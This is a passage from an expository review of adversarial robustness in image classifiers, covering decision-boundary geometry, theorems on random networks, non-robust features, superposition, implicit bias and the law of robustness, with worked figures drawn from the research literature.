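Noise and attacks push a picture towards the same decision boundary, the surface on which the network's answer changes. If the boundary is flat, the error rate under noise determines how far away it is. Gaussian noise of scale $\sigma$ adds an independent random number with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every colour value. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can carry the picture across, and that part is a single random number with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many inputs there are. If the boundary is a distance $d$ away, the error rate is $\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal number falls below $t$. Solving for the distance gives

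$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, work through a case with an error rate of 1% at $\sigma = 0.1$. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is −2.33, the boundary is 2.33$\sigma$, or 0.23, away. A typical noise vector for a CIFAR-10 picture has length $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, or 5.54, which is 24 times that distance. With only three inputs, the noise would have length 0.17 and would usually be too short to reach the boundary. Extra inputs make the noise longer but don't move it any further towards the boundary.

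A classifier that is right on 99% of heavily noisy copies of an input can still misclassify the input after a change less than half the size of the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. If its decision boundary is flat, the boundary lies beyond the full budget only when the classifier errs on fewer than 3 in 10 million noisy copies at this noise scale.

Ford and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, some with standard training and some trained on noisy pictures, and on one CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples. For each test picture, they found the noise scale at which the network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies, used PGD to search for the nearest error, and compared the two numbers with the prediction for a flat boundary. Most pictures lay close to the predicted line. The adversarially trained network departed from it the most, and its errors were farther away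 than predicted. The measured distances are upper limits, because PGD can miss a closer error.

One of their pictures, a panda, shows how the formula can mislead. Under noise of scale 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula puts the boundary with that label 0.246 away, and a search aimed at the label found an error at 0.189. But a search that accepted any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. The formula estimates the distance only to the mistake whose rate was measured, and a different mistake may be ten times closer. The formula also failed for an MNIST network trained on adversarial examples, which resisted small attacks better but did no better under noise.

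A weaker result, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, holds for boundaries of every shape. If a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies (less than half) are errors, then at least half of all the noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. A flat boundary reaches this limit exactly, so no other shape keeps errors farther away at the same error rate. The inequality does not bound the distance from the clean picture to an error. Ford and colleagues ran 200 steps of PGD from 1,000 noisy copies of each picture and found that the five networks were already close to the limit. Moving errors farther from noisy pictures therefore requires making them rarer under noise.

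### Stable under noise and fragile under attack

The same geometry explains why a fragile network can look stable under random noise. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that if the decision boundary is nearly flat, a change in a random direction must be about $\sqrt{n}$ times as long as the shortest harmful change to flip the answer, where $n$ is the number of input dimensions. For ImageNet pictures the factor is about 400, so noise strong enough to flip the answer is plainly visible.

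Fawzi and colleagues also studied an attacker who can search only within $m$ randomly chosen directions out of $n$. This attacker needs a change $\sqrt{n/m}$ times as long as the shortest harmful one, so an attacker limited to 1% of the directions needs a change only ten times as long. On four networks, the measured lengths at 1% were between 4% and 10% above this prediction on average. In one demonstration, they built the change entirely out of shifted and rescaled copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". The change was invisible in the final picture, but the network classified it as a pineapple.

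Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, show in a simple model that accuracy, fragility and stability under noise can occur together. Each of two classes fills a ball of radius 1, and the centres are only 0.1 apart, so the balls overlap. The classifier puts a flat boundary halfway between the centres. With 10,000 inputs and points spread evenly through the balls, their bounds guarantee three things:

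- The classifier errs on at most 2 points in a million.
- A chosen change of length 0.1 can make it err on all but 2 points in a million.
- A random change of length up to 0.5 leads to an error at most 0.4% of the time.

Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies very close to any flat slice through its centre, so almost every point is about 0.05 from the boundary and on the correct side of it. That small margin protects against random noise but not against an attacker. In a variant where the margin shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows, random changes also cause errors at a steady rate.

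For a single picture at distance $\varepsilon$ from a flat boundary, Sutton and colleagues bound the chance that a random change of length up to $\delta$ crosses it:

$$P \le \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2}$$

With 3,072 inputs and random changes up to ten times as long as the shortest harmful one, the chance of an error is at most 1 in 10 million per attempt. In tests on real networks, each picture that a gradient-based attack could turn into an error was also given 2,000 random changes, up to five or ten times as long as the attack's change.

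| Test pictures | Inputs | Fooled by the attack | Of these, fooled by random changes up to 5 times as long | Up to 10 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90.0% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 53.0% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.0% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | not measured | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 150,528 | 97.1% | not measured | 1.4% |

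The first three rows are medians over networks that each told two classes apart, and the last two rows come from ordinary networks with 1,000 classes. The attack clearly needs much smaller changes than noise does, and the gap is largest for the biggest pictures. However, the results fit the flat-boundary bound poorly. On CIFAR-10, 2,000 random changes ten times as long as the attack's should fool the network on at most about 0.02% of the pictures, but they fooled it on 40.6%. Either the boundaries bend at that distance, or the attack overestimated how far away they were. The second explanation is plausible because the attack looked for the smallest change along only one direction. If the true distance were half as long, about 0.3% of the random changes would cross a flat boundary, and 2,000 attempts would almost certainly include one that did.

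Testing with random noise can therefore miss nearby errors. Suppose a tester adds noise of scale 0.1 to a CIFAR-10 photograph 2,000 times and the network makes no mistakes. The true error rate could still be around 0.15%, which for a flat boundary allows an error at a distance of 0.30, inside the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Ruling out errors within the budget would take about 10 million noisy copies of every photograph. Stronger noise needs fewer copies, since at a scale of 0.25 a boundary 0.5 away produces errors on 2.3% of them. But the tester must then assume that the boundary stays flat out to the length of that noise, about 14, and the panda picture shows how badly such an estimate can miss the nearest error. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) bases a general theory on the distinction between whether a harmful change exists and whether a particular search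 finds it.

### Networks with random weights

The arguments so far rely on networks being nearly linear around each picture. A series of theorems proves this for untrained networks, whose weights are still random. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ2 Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) covered ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) removed that restriction for networks with two layers, and *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the result to any fixed number of layers. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proved it for convolutional networks, which apply the same small set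 of weights at every position in a picture.

Daniely and Mehalel consider a network with one output $H(x)$, whose sign is the answer. Their argument uses three facts, each of which holds with high probability:

1. The output is small: $|H(x)| \le a$.
2. The gradient of the output with respect to the input is not small: its length is at least $C$.
3. The gradient barely changes nearby: at every point within a distance of $2a/C$, it differs from the gradient at $x$ by at most $C/3$.

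Together, the second and third facts imply that the gradient has length at least $2C/3$ everywhere within that distance. An attacker who follows the gradient along a path of length $2a/C$ therefore changes the output by at least $\frac{2a}{C}\cdot\frac{2C}{3} = \frac{4a}{3}$, which is more than $a$, so the sign flips. The full proof shows that a single straight step of similar length also works with probability at least 95%.

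The path is short compared with the picture because the picture's length grows with the number of values in it, while $a$ and $C$ do not. If $a$ were 1 and $C$ were 0.5, the path would have length 4. A picture with 3,072 values of size about 1 has length 55, so the change would be 7% of the picture's length. With 150,528 values it would be 1%. As in the linear unit, the output is small relative to the gradient because a random gradient is nearly perpendicular to the picture. Even for a random linear unit, a change much shorter than $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the picture's length usually cannot flip the sign, so the result is close to the best possible for an attacker.

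The theorem covers only untrained networks with smooth activation functions. This excludes the ReLU, although Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that similar ideas would work there. The number of layers must stay constant as the input size grows, and no layer may be much wider than the one before. The condition on depth matters because Bartlett and colleagues proved that a random ReLU network is almost constant if its depth grows fast enough with the input size, and a constant output never changes sign.

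The theorems cover random networks and leave the behaviour of trained ones largely unexplained. A random network has not learned to give correct answers, so the proofs show that its outputs are unstable but not that it loses accuracy. Training changes the weights, which could make outputs larger relative to gradients or bend the decision boundary. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) cites proofs for some trained networks, but only ones with two layers.

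Some experimental evidence suggests that the pattern survives training. Daniely and Schacham trained networks of two to eight layers to tell even digits from odd ones, then searched for adversarial examples near 1,000 pictures scaled to length 28. They found one within a few units of most pictures. Yet training can also change the outcome a great deal, as Mądry and colleagues' protected CIFAR-10 network kept far more of its accuracy under PGD than their unprotected ones did. The number of inputs therefore cannot fully explain the fragility, and the features that training selects must matter too.

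### Whether adversarial examples are unavoidable

Other theorems assume nothing about the network and derive its fragility from the data. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues used a toy task in which a classifier must tell which of two spheres with the same centre an input lies on. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) gives the radii as 1 and 1.3. Suppose that, in 3,072 dimensions, a classifier errs on 1% of the inner sphere. These errors are farthest from the other points when they form a single round cap. Even then, half of the sphere lies within about 0.042 of an error, because almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface is close to its equator. The other sphere is 0.3 away, so the errors are not caused by a real similarity between the classes.

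The conclusion depends on the classifier making some errors. A rule that classifies points by whether their distance from the centre exceeds 1.15 makes none, and every point is then 0.15 from the boundary. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructs a robust classifier for this task, but notes that training standard networks to be robust on it becomes extremely difficult as the dimension grows.

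Other theorems aim to cover perfect classifiers as well. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, derive an upper limit on the robustness of every classifier, assuming that a smooth process generates the data from random numbers. Shafahi and colleagues, in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), treat pictures as points in a cube whose sides run from 0 to 1. If the data are not too concentrated and the classifier assigns a class less than half of the cube's volume, most points of that class are either misclassified or close to a point that the classifier labels differently. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) calls the volume condition reasonable for any classifier with more than two classes. The guarantee is considerably weaker for ℓ∞ changes, which researchers test most often.

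In Shafahi and colleagues' theorem, any nearby point that the classifier labels differently is an adversarial example. If two classes fill neighbouring parts of the cube, some of those points belong to the other class, so the different label is correct. Daniely and Schacham make a related objection to such theorems. If the data made every classifier fragile, people would be fragile too, yet researchers call these inputs adversarial because people still label them correctly. The cases that need explaining are those where a robust classifier exists but training does not find it.

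The assumption about the data is also doubtful for photographs. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other and objects have regular shapes, so real pictures fill only a tiny, structured part of the cube. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, concludes that the concentration of high-dimensional space probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself. Structure can have a large effect. If the two spheres had only 50 dimensions, a classifier with a 1% error rate could keep half of its points about 0.33 from the nearest error, more than the gap between the spheres.

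Structure in the data does not stop an attacker from changing all 3,072 colour values. Sutton and colleagues review the hypothesis that adversarial changes push a picture out of the region where real pictures lie, in directions along which the training data never vary. The network has no training examples there, and small sensitivities in those directions can add up as they do in the linear unit. If so, the fragility results from training on limited data, and a different training method could reduce it. Ford and colleagues accept that hard limits on robustness may exist, but suggest that current classifiers may not be near them.

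## Why ordinary training settles on fragile features

Standard training lowers a network's average loss, and the network can use any pattern that helps predict the label to do so. Photographs of cats contain ears and whiskers, but they may also contain faint regularities in the colour values that people wouldn't notice and that occur more often in pictures of cats than of ships. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that image datasets contain many such patterns, that networks rely on them, and that attackers fool networks by reversing them.

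### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, such as a score for how furry a picture looks. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still agrees with the label after an attacker has changed each input as harmfully as the perturbation set allows:

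$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful, non-robust feature helps predict the label on unperturbed inputs but can stop doing so when the inputs are perturbed. The standard loss depends only on unperturbed inputs, so training does not favour a robust feature over an equally useful fragile one.

An invented example with two inputs shows how strongly training can favour the fragile one. The first input averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the inputs are normally distributed and independent within each class, the most accurate classifier weights each by its average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40. An attacker who can make a change of ℓ2 length 0.2 can move the second input from its cat average to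 its dog average.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Uses both inputs | 98.7% | 9.0% |
| Uses only the first input | 84.1% | 78.8% |

The attacker uses nearly the whole budget on the second input, where a change of 0.2 turns a typical cat value into a typical dog value. Ilyas and colleagues analyse the general version of this problem, with two normally distributed classes in many dimensions. They prove that adversarial training does not change the estimated class averages but raises the estimated variances, which lowers the weight on low-variance inputs such as the second one.

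### Training on wrongly labelled pictures

To show that real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on pictures whose labels looked wrong to people. The procedure has four steps.

1. Train a standard network on the original pictures.
2. Pick a wrong class for each training picture, and use an attack to make a small change that leads the network to choose that class.
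3. Store the altered picture with the wrong class as its label. A person sees, for example, a dog labelled "cat".
4. Train a new network on these pictures alone, and test it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

In one version, they chose the wrong class at random for each picture. In the other, they used a fixed rule that gave all pictures of one class the same wrong label.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
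|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random wrong label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, wrong label by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing scores 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule is the harder test because it consistently pairs the visible content of the training pictures with the wrong label. If every dog is labelled "cat", a network that learns from the shape of dogs will call the test dogs cats. The new network's score of 43.7% means that it learned something from the tiny alterations that also holds for ordinary photographs.

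In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the fragile features from the data. For each training picture, they took an unrelated picture and altered it until the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it as it did to the training picture. A network given standard training on the altered pictures had good clean accuracy and some robust accuracy. When they used a standard network to make the pictures instead, the new network had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness. They concluded that fragility is partly a property of the dataset.

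The same idea could explain transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example computed for one network to fool others. Networks trained on similar data would pick up similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-rule pictures. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

### Objections to the experiment

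The attack in step 2 might have added faint traces of robust features, such as a slight blue tint in pictures relabelled "plane". Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this by training a linear classifier on the altered pictures using only provably robust features. In the random-label version, the classifier scored 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set, so part of that version's 63.3% can come from robust features. In the fixed-rule version it scored 6.8%, below the 10% expected from guessing. Goh therefore found no leakage there and accepted that non-robust features plausibly account for most of that result.

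Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. The method attacks one network while requiring ten others trained on the same task to stay correct, which steers the search away from patterns that all the networks share. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, using both ordinary PGD and the new attack.

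| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the network under attack | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network in the same way | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| New network's accuracy on correct labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| New network's agreement with the shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

A network trained on the new examples learned to match the visible shapes to their wrong labels. Adversarial examples without useful features therefore exist, and a network that relied only on robust features might still be vulnerable to them. The original effect also varies in strength. In the PGD column, the new network followed the misleading shapes more often than the hidden patterns, but with an ℓ2 attack it followed the hidden patterns slightly more often, 33.2% of the time against 27.3%.

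Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features. They also pointed out that the examples from which networks learned nothing were the ones that failed to transfer between networks, as their explanation of transfer predicts.

Nakkiran also constructed a task with no fragile features at all. Each picture is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these pictures until it reproduced 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 then flipped its answer on almost every test picture. The network was robust after one pass through the data and became fragile as it memorised the wrong labels.

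Another challenge concerns whether non-robust features should count as features. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, built datasets that contained only robust or only non-robust features and trained networks on them with several methods. Some were self-supervised, meaning that the network learns from pictures without labels, for example by filling in hidden patches or removing noise. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, supervised training on the non-robust pictures reached 64.5% of the accuracy reached with ordinary pictures. For a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise, the figure was only 14.1%. With the robust pictures, the figures were 88.0% for supervised training and 86.1% for the diffusion model.

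Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one kind of training. This narrows the original claim but doesn't undermine its main point, since a shortcut that works for supervised classifiers is enough to make them fragile. Their other finding, that networks trained on the "robust" pictures showed little robustness under AutoAttack, is more damaging because it leaves the companion experiment as weak evidence that filtering the data makes a network robust.

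### Texture and fine detail

Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2018 that networks trained on ImageNet rely more on texture, such as fur or brickwork, than on the shape of the object, and that a stronger preference for shape improves robustness. Their account fits the accuracy lost under common corruptions, because noise and blur damage texture long before they hide an outline.

A related account is based on the frequencies in a picture. High-frequency content changes from one pixel to the next, as fine grain does, while low-frequency content changes gradually across the picture. Blur removes high frequencies and noise obscures them, whereas fog mainly affects low ones. In 2019, Yin and colleagues used this distinction to analyse which corruptions a network withstands.

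*Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a large comparison by Gavrikov and Keuper in 2024 found several of these assumptions about bias do not hold for network robustness. Knowing that a network is biased towards texture or fine detail is therefore not enough to predict how accurate it will be on damaged pictures.

Yang and colleagues measure stability inside the network without naming the fragile property. For each internal feature, they divide the change in its value by the change in the picture. In a standard ResNet-18, the share of stable features shrank from layer to layer under both noise and fog. They kept either the more stable or the less stable half of the first stage's features and retrained the final classification step on clean pictures. The network with the stable half lost less accuracy under corruption. The test covered only common corruptions,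 and a PGD attack may exploit different features.

### Features that share directions

Fragility could also come from how a network stores its features. Researchers often model a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's values. A layer with 20 values has room for only 20 directions at right angles to each other. If most features are absent from most inputs, the network can store many more by letting the directions overlap slightly. This is called superposition, and its cost is interference, because activating one feature slightly activates all those that overlap with it. If $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ its direction, with length 1, the network reads feature $j$ as

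$$a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j)$$

Features that overlap with a target feature add little to it on ordinary inputs, because few of them are active. An attacker can activate many at once. If 200 features each overlap with the target by 0.1, raising each by 0.05 adds 1.0 to the target. Small changes add up in the same way in a linear unit, but here they act on internal features as well as colour values.

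In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose that a major cause of adversarial examples, and possibly the main one, is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so that their directions overlap. This would explain why the perturbations look like meaningless noise, since the attacker changes many features that are unrelated to the target except that their directions overlap with it. They trained small models to compress 100 features into 20 values and reconstruct them. Models that packed in more features were more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced the packing.

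Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so Gorton and Lewis used a proxy for superposition. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of learned features, on ResNet-18 networks with different amounts of adversarial training. The activity of the more robust networks was easier to rebuild, which suggests less superposition. They could not change superposition directly in these networks to test whether robustness changed as a result.

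Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the mechanism on an artificial task in which they could recompute the correct answer after every attack. The network had to say which of several groups of inputs had the largest total, after squeezing all the groups through a narrow layer. If $W_e$ holds the weights into that layer and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions that represent the correct and the wrong class, the best attack is

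$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

The changes PGD found closely matched this direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 is a perfect match). When the layer was wide enough to give each class its own direction, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. Transfer of adversarial examples between networks rose from 5% to 98% as correlations in the training data forced the networks to arrange their directions in the same way.

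The evidence is weaker for image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers, a common type of image network, and compared each attack's effect on the classes with the effect predicted from interference. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had 2 values and 0.16 when it had 10, one for each class. Standard CIFAR-10 networks have no such narrow layer and still lose almost all their accuracy under PGD, so interference between class directions in the last layer cannot explain most of their fragility, though interference in earlier layers might. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability.

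*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) found that a network can become more robust without reducing superposition, which the simple version of the theory does not predict. The paper measures superposition as the effective number of features per neuron, using sparse autoencoders and counting features by how evenly the activity spreads over them. For example, four equally active features count as four, so a layer that carries them with two neurons has a superposition of 2. Adversarial training lowered superposition when the task was hard or the network small, but raised it when the task was easy and the network had capacity to spare. The network became more robust in both cases.

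Superposition and non-robust features may be two parts of one process. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) gave a small model 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Adversarial training made the model drop exactly the 70 weak features, leaving it fewer features to represent. The set-up makes this outcome likely, however, because the weak features never exceed 0.2, while the attack can shift the input by a tenth of the average input length, or roughly 1, which is enough to erase or reverse any weak feature. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Arora et al. (2026) note that the attack formula for a toy model does not by itself establish superposition as the source of vulnerability.

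### What gradient descent prefers

Many different settings of the weights fit the same training data, and the training algorithm determines which of them the network ends up with. This tendency is the algorithm's implicit bias. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, larger weights still lower the loss by making it more confident, so the weights keep growing and only their proportions settle. For two-layer ReLU networks under gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, mathematicians have proved that the proportions approach a stationary point of this problem:

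$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,\Phi(\theta;x_i)\ge 1 \ \text{ for every training example } i$$

Here $\Phi$ is the network's output, and its sign is the predicted class. Roughly, training searches for the smallest weights that classify every example with a fixed confidence. Small weights do not guarantee that the inputs are far from the decision boundary.

For example, a training set might contain 100 inputs of 3,072 values each, all at right angles to each other and of Euclidean length 55, with half in each class. One network that fits them has two neurons, each of which sums the input's similarity to all 50 training inputs of one class. Another has 100 neurons, one per training input, each with a threshold that keeps its output at zero until the input is at least halfway to its training input.

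| Network | Sum of squared weights | Shortest change that cancels a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 pooled neurons | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| 100 separate neurons | 200 | 28 |

The pooled network has far smaller weights, so the bias favours it. An attacker defeats it by subtracting a little of every example of the correct class and adding a little of every example of the other class. Each of these changes is too small to reach the thresholds in the other network.

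Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that, under certain assumptions about the data, gradient flow in two-layer ReLU networks leads to fragile solutions even where robust ones exist. Their theorem concerns how far a training example must be moved before the network misclassifies it. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the argument to new data drawn from clusters whose centres are nearly at right angles. In that setting, the implicit bias of gradient flow leads to networks that generalise well to new examples but can still be fooled by small, chosen changes.

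Changing the activation function can reverse this outcome. Min and Vidal proved in 2025 that gradient flow finds robust classifiers for clustered data if the network uses polynomial ReLUs, which raise each signal to a power. A plausible reason is that this shrinks weak signals much more than strong ones, so weak signals from every cluster no longer add up to much. The theorem covers shallow networks and idealised training.

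Real training takes a finite number of steps, and Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, show how slowly it can approach the most robust solution. They study two neurons and two training points, one at −1 and one at +1. The best decision boundary lies at 0, a distance of 1 from both points. Gradient descent does move towards it, but after $t$ steps the remaining error is proportional to $1/\ln(t)$. The boundary lies at

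$$x^\star(t) = \frac{b_2-b_1}{w_1-w_2}$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the neurons' weights and $b_1$ and $b_2$ their offsets. The numerator settles at a value set by the random starting weights, while the denominator grows only logarithmically. In more than 10% of successful runs the numerator settles at 1 or more. To come within 0.01 of the best boundary, such a run needs a denominator of at least 100, which takes more than $10^{40}$ steps.

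This shows that longer training is a poor way to obtain the last bit of robustness, but it does not explain severe fragility. With a numerator of 1 and a step size of 0.05, the boundary after a million steps is less than 0.1 from the best position, so the network keeps about 90% of the possible margin. The fragile solutions in the high-dimensional theorems are much less robust, and training reaches them because its bias leads to them.

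### Too few examples and too few weights

A network might also be fragile because it lacks the resources to be robust. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning, even for simple data. A calculation with a similar model shows why. Each example has 3,072 input values. Each value averages +1 or −1, with the signs reversed between the two classes, and has noise with a standard deviation of 4. The learner multiplies each training example by its label, +1 or −1, and averages the results to get its weights. An attacker may change every input value by 0.5.

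| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.96% | 1.5% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 99.8% |

When a classifier is trained on one example, most of each weight is noise. These errors largely cancel on a new, unaltered input, but an attacker can exploit every one of them. Training on ten examples averages out enough of the noise to remove the problem. A robust classifier exists in both cases, but one example doesn't contain enough information to find it.

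Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness concerns the number of weights. Suppose that a network fits $n$ noisy training examples with $d$ inputs each more closely than the noise should allow. The law says that its output can stay smooth, meaning that small input changes always produce small output changes, only if the number of weights $p$ is at least about $n\cdot d$. With fewer, the steepest slope $L$ of the output must be at least

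$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures with 3,072 values each, so $nd$ is about 154 million. A network with 15 million weights would have to be at least about three times as steep as one with 154 million. Photographs vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways, though, and the effective $d$ is correspondingly smaller. If it were 100, 5 million weights would be enough. The law is also only a lower limit, so a large network may still be steep.

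Bubeck and Sellke left open whether the law affects robust generalisation, that is, whether a low loss under attack on the training data carries over to new data. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect the two for prediction of a number with squared error. If the labels contain noise of variance $\sigma^2$, no network can have an average test loss below $\sigma^2$. A smooth network that has fitted the noise has a lower training loss than that, even under attack. If $\hat R_0$ is its clean training loss and $\rho$ the attacker's budget, the gap between test and training loss under attack is at least

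$$\sigma^2 - \big(\sqrt{\hat R_0} + L\rho\big)^2$$

With a noise variance of 0.04, a training loss of 0.01, a slope of 1 and a budget of 0.05, the gap is at least 0.0175. The network looks robust on its training data because it has smoothly memorised the noise in that data.

More and colleagues ask how steep a network must be when the data can have any distribution. Over all functions with a given slope $L$, accounting for the attacker doesn't change the known lower limit, which requires $L$ to grow at least in proportion to $n^{1/d}$. For CIFAR-10's $n$ and $d$ that quantity is 1.004, so the limit places almost no constraint on real image classifiers. When they consider only functions that already have a low loss, the limit does depend on the attacker's budget. They prove these results but don't test them on trained networks.

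### Which explanations conflict

Most of these explanations concern different questions and can be true together. An attack gains its force because many small changes to the input add up. Non-robust features, superposition and small-weight solutions are possible reasons why a network spreads its evidence so thinly that these changes can affect its output. Nakkiran's black and white pictures are a small-scale example of the mechanism behind the law of robustness, since fitting wrong labels among correct ones forces the network's output to change steeply between neighbouring inputs.

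Researchers disagree most clearly about whether fragility comes from the data or the network. Ilyas and colleagues say that it does not depend on a particular type of model or training method. Vardi and colleagues prove that, for the data they study, a robust network exists but gradient flow does not find it, and Min and Vidal obtain robustness by changing the neurons. Stevinson and colleagues take an intermediate position: the same feature can be robust or fragile, depending on whether the network stores it apart from the directions that decide the answer. These positions differ less than they seem to, because Ilyas and colleagues themselves describe a dataset on which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but training with any standard loss leads to a fragile one.

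The accounts also imply different remedies. If fragile features in the data are the main cause, the developer has to penalise their use during training and accept some loss of clean accuracy. If the bias of gradient descent is the cause, a different activation function or optimiser could help without that loss. The resource arguments suggest that more data and larger networks should help. Removing useful non-robust features is unlikely to be enough, because Nakkiran's attack found errors on 98.6% of attempts without using them.

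## Choosing which changes to train against

The perturbation set determines which altered inputs the network learns from, what a tester can later measure, and which failures remain even if the optimiser works perfectly.

### Three ways to state the goal

The simplest option is a list $C$ of alterations that the network will probably meet. Training minimises the average loss over the list:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[L(\theta, c(x), y)\big]$$

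Training a network for low average error over a list of alterations takes little more computation than standard training and improves typical performance under those alterations. It does not address alterations missing from the list, or rare ones whose errors have little effect on the average.

The developer can instead train on the worst change within a size limit:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

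Adversarial training prepares a network for deliberate attacks that keep the size of the change within a set limit, but it requires running an attack on every training example. It does not guarantee accuracy under changes outside that limit, which include most fog and rain.

The last option lets the source of the data shift. An imagined adversary replaces the training distribution $P$ with the worst distribution $Q$ within a distance $\rho$ of it:

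$$\min_\theta\; \max_{Q:\,D(Q,P)\le\rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

Statisticians call this distributionally robust optimisation. If $D$ measures how far the examples move on average, the adversary can leave 90 of 100 pictures unchanged and move the other ten by ten times the average. In a simpler version, the developer sorts the data into groups and the adversary only changes how common each group is. If a network errs on 2% of daytime pictures, 5% of foggy ones and 20% of night ones, the worst mixture is all night, so training concentrates on night pictures. This protects against a change in the mix of conditions, but not against a condition missing from the data.

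### Protection against one distortion rarely carries over to another

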